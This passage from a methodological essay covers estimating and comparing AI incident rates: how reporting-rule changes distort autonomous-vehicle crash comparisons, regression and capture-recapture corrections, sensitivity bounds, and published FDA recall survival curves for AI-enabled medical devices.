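The first row keeps more than three times as many crashes, and a tow has always made an automated-driving crash reportable. But a tow doesn't necessarily mean serious damage, because companies recover any car that can't resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. The share of crashes with an injury or air bag deployment barely changed, so the jump from 29% to 50% probably reflects recovery practices or a different mix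 of companies more than worse crashes.

Differences in how companies fill in reports can also distort a filter that seems neutral. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering for "None" from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

If the fields aren't enough, researchers can recode incidents from the written accounts. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS crash rates, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of 736 crashes to the police. They excluded 577 (78%), keeping 35.5% of Cruise's crashes but only 18.2% of Waymo's, which nearly doubled Cruise's count relative to Waymo's.

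Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. A language model can read faster, but when Jang made edits that should have had no effect, the model's judgement changed in about 18% of cases. The model also judged 17.9% of crashes with an air bag deployment not worth reporting to the police, because the company's account didn't mention the air bag.

Recoding can't correct for a change in how thoroughly companies or editors apply the same definition. If B's incidents became more likely to be recorded because the regulator began fining companies that failed to report, B's recorded hazard would still be four times A's after recoding.

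### Comparing systems within one reporting regime

An analyst can avoid the effect of a rule change by using only data from a period when one set of rules applied. Follow-up can end for every unit when the rules change, or begin then, with delayed entry for units already in service. The analyst doesn't need to know how much the change affected recording, but still has to assume that, within the chosen period, the database was equally likely to record an incident from either system.

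Suppose the analyst counts only the 24 months after the rule change. Both fleets then have B's recorded hazard of 0.04 per month, so 38.3% of the cars in each have no recorded incident in that period, and the false difference disappears.

However, this compares A's third and fourth years of service with B's first two. Suppose every car in both fleets had a true hazard of 0.05 for its first 24 months and 0.03 after that. B would still be at 38.3%, but A would be at 56.2% and look safer, even though the fleets are equally safe at every age.

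The analyst also has to decide whether to include A's cars that had a recorded incident before the change. Standard delayed entry leaves them out, because the curve follows only units that have not yet had an incident. This is harmless if all cars have the same hazard. But if half the cars in each fleet had a true hazard of 0.09 and half 0.01, the riskier cars would be more likely to have a recorded incident before the change and be left out. A's remaining cars would then be at 56% after the next 24 months, compared with 50% for B. Counting each car's first incident after the change, regardless of earlier incidents, puts both fleets at 50%.

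The analyst could compare the fleets at the same age under the same rules by waiting until B's cars have also completed their fourth year. That would require 48 months without another rule change. The first two regimes under the federal crash order lasted about two years each, and the current order runs only until April 2028, less than three years after it took effect.

Public federal files give only the month of each crash, so an analyst splitting them at 16 June 2025 should leave out all of that month. Waymo publishes the exact dates of its crashes and labels each with the version of the order that applied, but an analyst comparing Waymo with a rival would need the same details about the rival's crashes.

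### Regression with terms for system, age and regime

A regression can use data from both regimes. In a Cox model, the recorded hazard of a car at age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βB + γR)

Here B is 1 for a car in fleet B and 0 for one in fleet A, and R is 1 once the new rule applies and 0 before. The model estimates exp(β), the hazard ratio between the fleets, and exp(γ), the factor by which the rule multiplied recorded hazards. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can change with age in any way, because the model compares cars only with others of the same age.

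The model can't separate the difference between the systems (β) from the effect of the rule (γ) using only data from the first 24 months after the change. Up to age 24 months, all of A's records come from the old regime and all of B's from the new one. The ratio of 4 between them equals exp(β + γ), so the rule could have quadrupled recording or B could be four times as dangerous. Only A has cars older than 24 months. If the analyst waits another 24 months, both fleets will have records for ages 24 to 48 months under the new rule. The ratio at those ages is 1, so exp(β) is 1 and exp(γ) is 4.

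A Poisson regression, which models incident counts, can give an answer sooner if the analyst assumes that the hazard doesn't change with age. Fleet A's recorded hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.04 at the rule change, so the regression estimates a fourfold increase from the rule and no difference between the fleets. But the model would fit equally well if A's cars had begun to wear out at month 24 and the rule had had no effect.

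Fleets that add cars gradually provide better evidence because some of their cars reach a given age before the rule change and others reach it afterward. Comparing the two groups at that age shows the effect of the rule if both have the same true hazard. A software update at about the same time as the rule change would break this assumption.

#### Age, calendar date and deployment date

Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem. For every unit,

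deployment date + age = calendar date

Suppose the recorded hazard rises by 1% for each month of a car's age. With a as age, p as calendar date and c as deployment date, all in months, a = p − c, so

exp(0.01a) = exp(0.01p) × exp(−0.01c)

The data would look the same if cars didn't age at all, reporting improved by 1% every month and each month's new cars were 1% safer than the last. Adding cars or following them for longer wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, because the equation holds for every observation. The analyst has to use outside knowledge to set one of the three trends, for example by assuming that software doesn't wear out.

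The effect of an abrupt change on a known date is easier to estimate, because a smooth trend can't produce a sudden step. Regression therefore works better for a new legal threshold than for a gradual loss of interest among journalists.

In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for public attention, measured by Google searches for the word, and for the popularity of deepfake software. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series showed a lasting rise from March 2022. However, serious incidents also cause people to search, so adjusting for searches can remove some of the real increase.

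#### One rule, different effects

A single regime term assumes that the rule change multiplied every system's recorded rate by the same factor. Suppose two robotaxi companies have equal true hazards and the same mileage before and after the $1,000 threshold. Half of company X's crashes are minor bumps that no longer count, but only a tenth of company Y's are. X's recorded rate falls from 1 to 0.5 and Y's from 1 to 0.9. A Poisson regression with one regime term would estimate Y's hazard as 1.27 times X's (1.9/1.5).

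Figures from Teoh and colleagues suggest that such differences are realistic. Keeping only the crashes they judged would be reported to police would have removed 64.5% of Cruise's crashes and 81.8% of Waymo's.

The analyst can let the rule's effect differ by company, but the regression then amounts to a separate comparison in each regime. In this example, those comparisons give ratios of 1 and 1.8, and the analyst would still have to decide which to believe.

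Crashes that were always reportable can help measure the rule's effect on each company. Suppose a company reports 90 minor crashes and 10 air bag deployments in the year before the change, and 60 minor crashes and 10 deployments in the year after. If its mix of actual crashes stayed the same, the rule reduced the recording of minor crashes by a third. With so few air bag deployments, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 74% reduction to a 70% increase.

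Rules that change in one state but not another offer a further check. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes using staggered regulation to study the effects of automation, and the same design could measure the effect of a reporting rule. An analyst would compare the change in a company's recorded rate in California with the change in Texas, assuming the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

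### Estimating recording probabilities from a second source

Suppose insurers' files contain 50 of fleet A's incidents from before the rule change, and 10 of these are also in the incident database. If the insurers' cases are typical, the database's recording probability was 0.2. Dividing A's recorded hazard of 0.01 by 0.2 gives a true hazard of 0.05. The same calculation for B, with a recording probability of 0.8, also gives 0.05.

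If incidents recur at random and the recording probability p is constant, raising the recorded curve to the power 1/p restores the true curve. For the two fleets, 0.787^5 and 0.383^1.25 both come to 0.30. But with 10 matches out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for A's p runs from about 0.11 to 0.33, so A's true hazard could be from 0.03 to 0.09 before allowing for any other error.

If neither source is complete, capture-recapture estimates how many incidents both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. With n₁ incidents in the first source, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

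N = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose two products have been in use for the same amount of time:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| In the first source, n₁ | 50 | 40 |
| In the second source, n₂ | 60 | 40 |
| In both, m | 30 | 10 |
| Different incidents recorded | 80 | 70 |
| Estimated total, N | 100 | 160 |

A has more recorded incidents, but B probably had more in total, because the small overlap between the two sources' records of B suggests that both missed many of its incidents. The estimate of B's total has a standard error of about 38, so chance could still explain the difference.

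A study of the nerve disease ALS in American military personnel shows how such a correction can change a comparison. Recorded rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for people deployed to the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 for others, a ratio of 1.5. After allowing for missed cases, *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) estimates the rates at 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio rose because the records had missed a larger share of cases among those deployed.

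#### What independence requires

The formula holds only if the two sources collect incidents independently. With ψ as the odds ratio between them, which is 1 when they are independent and higher when the same incidents tend to enter both, the number that both missed is

ψ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m)/m

For product A, this is 20 if ψ is 1 and 60 if ψ is 3. Changing ψ from 1 to 3 would raise A's total from 100 to 140 and B's from 160 to 340.

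An analyst can't determine ψ from the data, because ψ depends on the incidents that neither source recorded. With three or more sources, an analyst can model some of the links between them, but must still assume in the usual model that the most complex link is absent. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that this assumption places no restriction on the observed data, so an analyst can't use the data to test it.

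Severe incidents are more likely to enter every source, which makes the sources dependent even if their editors never see each other's work. Analysing severe and minor incidents separately reduces this dependence. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes the general version of this approach, which assumes independence only among cases with the same measured characteristics.

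Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by using incomplete logs to estimate a known total of AI agents' actions. With two logs that lost data in the same outages, the 95% intervals contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised this to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults. For AI incidents, this suggests pairing a news database with insurance claims or legally required reports rather than another news database.

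The analyst also has to recognise when two records describe the same incident. In one of Theodoro's tests, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of intervals containing the true value from 0.946 to 0.401, with no sign of a problem in the output.

AI incident databases have no shared identifier, so an analyst has to work out which records describe the same incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository differ in scope and data fields. Mengesha and colleagues note that the OECD monitor sometimes combines several events in one record. If the analyst missed 10 of product A's 30 matches, its estimated total number of incidents would rise from 100 to 150.

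### How unequal would recording have to be?

When no second source exists, an analyst can still calculate how unequal recording would have to be to explain the result. If k is the recording probability of system A divided by that of system B, then

true hazard ratio = recorded hazard ratio/k

A recorded ratio of 2 therefore reflects no real difference between A and B if the database records twice the share of A's incidents as of B's. The table assumes 65 recorded incidents, 43 for A and 22 for B, and equal exposure.

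| Recording of A relative to B, k | True hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

The result stops being statistically significant when k reaches about 1.2, and much larger values are plausible. k was 3 in the example of two car brands with different telemetry, and the rule change gave B four times A's recording probability. A twofold difference in news reports is therefore weak evidence, but a tenfold difference between two fleets that report under the same law would be much harder to attribute to differences in recording.

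Partial identification uses this reasoning to give a range of possible true ratios, like the earlier bounds for withdrawn units. If k lies between 1/1.5 and 1.5, a recorded ratio of 2 means a true ratio between 1.3 and 3. If the analyst knows only that the database records at least a share q of each system's incidents, the same recorded ratio means a true ratio between 2q and 2/q. Leaving aside sampling error, the ranking is then certain only if q is above one half. If the analyst can't assume any limit on recording, any true ratio is possible.

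*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends bounds of this kind for AI incident databases. It also suggests the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. For a ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4, because the confounder has to be linked to both the choice of system and the incidents. Unequal recording acts on the ratio directly, so a twofold difference in recording is enough to explain a ratio of 2. Quoting the E-value here would therefore overstate the result's robustness.

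### A procedure for the analyst

1. Choose the unit, the counting rule and the measure of exposure before looking at the results. List every rule change during the study and the systems it affected.
2. Recode all incidents to the narrowest definition in force throughout, and count how many each system loses.
3. Compare the systems within each regime, at the same ages where possible.
4. Use a regression to combine regimes only if the rule probably affected all the systems equally. Check its result against the separate comparisons.
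5. Trace a sample of each system's incidents in a source of a different kind, and estimate the recording probabilities.
6. Calculate the value of k that would erase the difference, and compare it with the evidence from step 5.
7. Repeat the analysis under other reasonable definitions, and claim only the differences that remain. Jang followed this rule, and dropped an apparent excess of reversing crashes that depended entirely on tows of the automated car.

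*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash reports collected for monitoring need further work before anyone can use them to compare systems. Readers can judge whether an analyst has done that work if the published curve comes with:

- the definition of a unit and an incident, and the freeze date;
- the source of the list of deployments, including those with no incident;
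- the date of each rule change and the ages of each system's units on that date;
- the number of units at risk, the exposure and the number of incidents for each system in each regime;
- the number of incidents lost through recoding, by system;
- the reasons why observation ended, with the number of units for each;
- the estimated recording probabilities and their source, or a statement that there are none;
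- the value of k at which the difference disappears.

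## What do published survival curves for deployed AI show?

The clearest published survival curves for deployed AI are for medical devices in the United States, and they track time to recall rather than time to incident. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI, with each device's authorisation date and submission number. It also publishes a database of recalls, so an analyst can follow every listed device from its authorisation, including the large majority that have never been recalled.

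FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* says the agency finds devices for its list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI terms, so the list is incomplete. This does little harm to a curve for listed devices, as long as a recall doesn't affect whether a device gets listed. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The curves therefore don't cover products like chatbots.

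### A curve for 950 devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 listed devices to the recall database between 15 and 30 November 2024. They found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one recall of three devices counted as three events, as did three recalls of one device. This gave 182 events. The Kaplan-Meier curve uses only each device's first recall.

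The estimated share of devices with no recall was 96.6% one year after clearance, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. The estimated five-year risk of recall is therefore 8.2%, higher than the crude 6.3%, because many of the devices were too new to have five years of follow-up. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found only 691 listed devices cleared by late July 2023, so roughly a quarter of the 950 had probably been on the market for less than a year and a half.

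The three percentages imply a hazard of about 3.5 first recalls per 100 devices in the first year, 1.6 a year in the second and third years, and 0.9 a year in the fourth and fifth. The hazard may fall because manufacturers find most faults early, or because the later figures come only from older devices, which may always have had fewer recalls.

Recalls that began before a device was cleared may also have distorted the first-year figure. One of the study's charts has a category for these recalls, but they don't belong on a curve that starts at clearance. If the analysis counted them as immediate recalls, it exaggerated the early drop.

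Lee and colleagues also report that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for devices in general cleared by the same route, 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison figure comes from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which followed 28,556 devices of all kinds for two to 12 years.

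Different lengths of follow-up could produce a gap of this size. Suppose two groups of devices are recalled at the same low, constant rate. If follow-up in one group is spread evenly between two and 12 years, 14% of its recalls will fall in the first year. If follow-up in the other group is spread evenly between zero and five years, the share will be 36%.

The right-hand side of the curve is hard to interpret because the row labelled "No. at risk" seems to contain the wrong numbers. It starts at 100, although the study had 950 devices, and is 94 at three years, when the curve is at 93.5%, so it apparently repeats the curve's height in percent. If so, the curve falls from 88% to 81% between years 12 and 15. A single recall would cause that drop if only about 13 devices were left, but readers can't tell whether that happened.

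Lee and colleagues list log-rank tests among their methods but report no log-rank result and plot one curve for all devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, which has a similar design, compares eight kinds of device, with a separate curve for each and a log-rank statistic of 36.0 (p < 0.001).

### A model of time to recall

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had recalls. They treated the other 860 as censored on 31 August 2024. Instead of drawing a Kaplan-Meier curve, they fitted a Weibull model, in which the probability of a recall by time t is

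F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/λ₀)^α × exp(η)]

Here λ₀ sets the time scale. The hazard rises over time if α is above 1, falls if α is below 1, and stays constant if α equals 1. The term η adds up the effects of the device's characteristics, each of which multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor.

The researchers had more than 30 candidate characteristics and only 43 recalls. They therefore used a Bayesian model whose starting assumptions pull each estimated effect towards zero unless the data strongly support it. These are the main results:

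| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Both a European safety notice and a US problem report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Ineligible for review by an outside body | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 |
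| No information on whether a clinical study took place, compared with a reported study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Ineligible to report malfunctions in summary form | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 |

Only the first two intervals exclude a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues used a looser standard, reporting an association when the ratio had at least an 80% probability under their model of being on one side of 1. Their main conclusion, that devices with missing study information have a higher hazard of recall, meets only the looser standard.

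The two studies also differ on timing. For a typical device with a clinical study and no reported problems, the model's estimated risk of recall is 0.31% after 30 days and 3.69% after 365. This risk is almost exactly proportional to time, so α must be close to 1 and the hazard nearly constant. The hazard implied by the Kaplan-Meier curve, however, falls by about three quarters over five years. Both results could be right if the riskiest devices had their first recalls early, so that those not yet recalled were safer. The studies also identified different sets of recalls.

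### Why the numbers of recalled devices differ

The 43 recalled devices come from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Lin and colleagues provide a third count.

| Study | Devices | With a recall | Where the recalls came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | Recall database, 15–30 November 2024 |
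| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Windecker and colleagues' extraction from FDA's website; follow-up to 31 August 2024 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Recall database, by submission number, 3 November 2024 |

Part of the gap of 17 between the first two studies comes from the later search. If all 950 devices had faced the first-year hazard for three more months, about eight would have had a first recall. The 47 additional devices would add about three more at the average rate.

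The other six or so probably reflect differences in how the researchers linked recalls to devices. Lee and colleagues don't name the field they matched on, so the published methods aren't enough to confirm this. They also don't explain the 47 additional devices. Lin and colleagues report that the list already had 950 entries on 7 August 2024, more than three weeks before the cutoff date for Windecker and colleagues' count of 903.

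### What the authorisation date leaves out

Both studies start the clock when FDA authorises a device, not when a hospital first uses it. Under FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), only marketed devices can be recalled, so a device can't have a recall between authorisation and going on sale. Suppose two devices have the same recall hazard of 0.03 per year once on sale, but one goes on sale at authorisation and the other a year later. Three years after authorisation, the probability of no recall is 91.4% for the first and 94.2% for the second.

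Some authorised devices may never go on sale, yet both studies keep them in the at-risk set until the end. If a fifth of the 950 devices had never reached a customer, the share of the remaining devices with no recall after five years would be about 89.8% instead of 91.8%.

Withdrawals without a formal recall have a similar effect. The FDA doesn't class a withdrawal as a recall if the product broke no rules or the violation was minor. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a permanent contraceptive device that its manufacturer withdrew without a formal recall despite major safety concerns. In studies like these, such a device would count as recall-free for years after it left the market.

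The number of installations behind each authorisation is unknown too, and neither study adjusted for use.

### A recall is a decision

The event on these curves is a recall, which a manufacturer or, rarely, FDA decides to make. A recall can mean removing a device or correcting it where it is, and FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* notes that customers don't always have to stop using the device. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market". Even in the most serious class of medical device recalls, 164 of 338 between 2019 and 2023 were corrections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA recalls don’t always remove products from the market*.

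Whether a change counts as a recall depends partly on what the manufacturer promised. In one of the FDA's examples, a blood test sold as having 95% sensitivity drops to 90%. Restoring it to 95% is a recall, but improving it from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. By the same logic, a rival test sold as having 90% sensitivity would need no recall, although it would miss as many cases as the faulty one.

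Many recalls of AI devices also have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list reasons such as a cracked probe handle, a faulty locking mechanism and lubricating grease that could cause marks on head scans. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by cause. Software accounted for 75, manufacturers were still investigating 37, and 50 had other causes.

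Recalls are also an unreliable guide to harm. Lin and colleagues marked only four of their 40 recalled devices as involving patient harm. They found 489 reports of adverse events across 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Only 14 of those 36 devices had a recall, so a recall curve would show the other 22 as free of events.

A higher recall rate can accompany stricter testing. Dubin and colleagues found that devices that had gone through premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, had 2.74 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44). FDA requires premarket approval for the devices that pose the greatest risk and often monitors them more closely afterwards, so this result doesn't show that trials make devices less safe.

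### Which group comparisons hold up

The difference between software-only devices and those that combine software with hardware is the most convincing. Recalls affected 14 of 664 software-only devices (2.1%) and 29 of 239 combined ones (12.1%), and the hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval well above 1. Unequal recording could explain that whole ratio only if a fault in a software-only device were less than a quarter as likely to lead to a recall as a fault in a combined one. At the lower end of the interval, about half as likely would be enough. Such a gap is possible, because manufacturers can fix some software through updates that they don't label as recalls. The difference therefore holds for recalls but is less certain for faults, and it doesn't show that the AI in the combined devices works any worse.

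The evidence on clinical testing is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They used logistic regression, which models only whether a device ever had a recall. They adjusted for time on the market by splitting devices into those cleared before 2020 and those cleared in 2020 or later. This puts a device cleared in January 2020 in the same group as one cleared in July 2024, although the study's curve implies about an 8% chance of a recall by November 2024 for the first and about 1% for the second.

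That regression also didn't adjust for hardware. In Ren and colleagues' data, recalls affected 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Their model, which adjusts for hardware, estimates one-year risks for a typical device of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both intervals are several times wider than the difference between these estimates. The difference is smaller in the model partly because of its cautious starting assumptions, but adjusting for hardware may well explain some of the reduction too.

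*PROACTIVE-AI* reports similar findings and presents them as support from an independent method. Its machine-learning model for predicting recalls relied most on the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. But the model was trained on the dataset that Lee and colleagues compiled, so the agreement is not a replication. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that a study of high-risk therapeutic devices found no major consistent link between the devices' characteristics and serious recalls.

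The comparison between publicly traded and private companies is unreliable without data on how much each device is used. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events, nearly ten times as many per device as private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. A simpler possibility is that public companies sell more copies of each device. Their recalls covered 98.7% of all recalled units, which fits that explanation, although it doesn't give the number in use.

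The hazard ratios for safety notices are partly circular. Manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective action, so a notice in Europe and a recall in the United States may concern the same fault. The model also counts each notice from the date the device was authorised, even if the manufacturer issued it years later. A regulator can't use the ratio of 4.28 to predict recalls without knowing whether the notice or the recall came first.

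As with any curve for a class of products, none of these comparisons ranks individual devices.

### No published curve from the general incident databases

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Kaplan-Meier curve based on the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor. Researchers have mostly used these sources for counts, shares and reporting delays. The AI Incident Database charts the growth in incidents and the outlets that cover them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository charts yearly changes in the mix of risks.

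More detailed studies have not used survival analysis either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, but reports only counts. Reliability statisticians, who routinely fit survival curves to machines, have also worked with the AI Incident Database. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes how one group cleaned 126 incidents by hand and found that 72 concerned reliability. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and argue that studying incidents as a population requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

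The medical-device studies could draw on several things that the general databases lack:

| Ingredient | AI medical devices | AI Incident Database and OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with no event | FDA's list | Missing |
| Start of the clock | Authorisation date | Missing |
| Link between event and system | Submission number | Names of products or companies, if the sources give them |
| Definition of the event | Recall, as defined in federal regulations | Harm or near harm, as judged by editors or a language model |
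| Date of the event | Date the recall began | Sometimes only the date of a report |
| Source of events | Manufacturers, which notify FDA of recalls | Mainly news coverage |
| Date and reason a system left service | Missing | Missing |

Event dates are often hard to establish. *Whose Risks Count?* could determine when the harm began for only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents drawn from public databases, or 48%. The researchers had to use the date in the record for the rest.

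The list of event-free systems would be the hardest part to supply. The FDA can list devices because manufacturers need its authorisation before selling them, but most AI products need no such authorisation.
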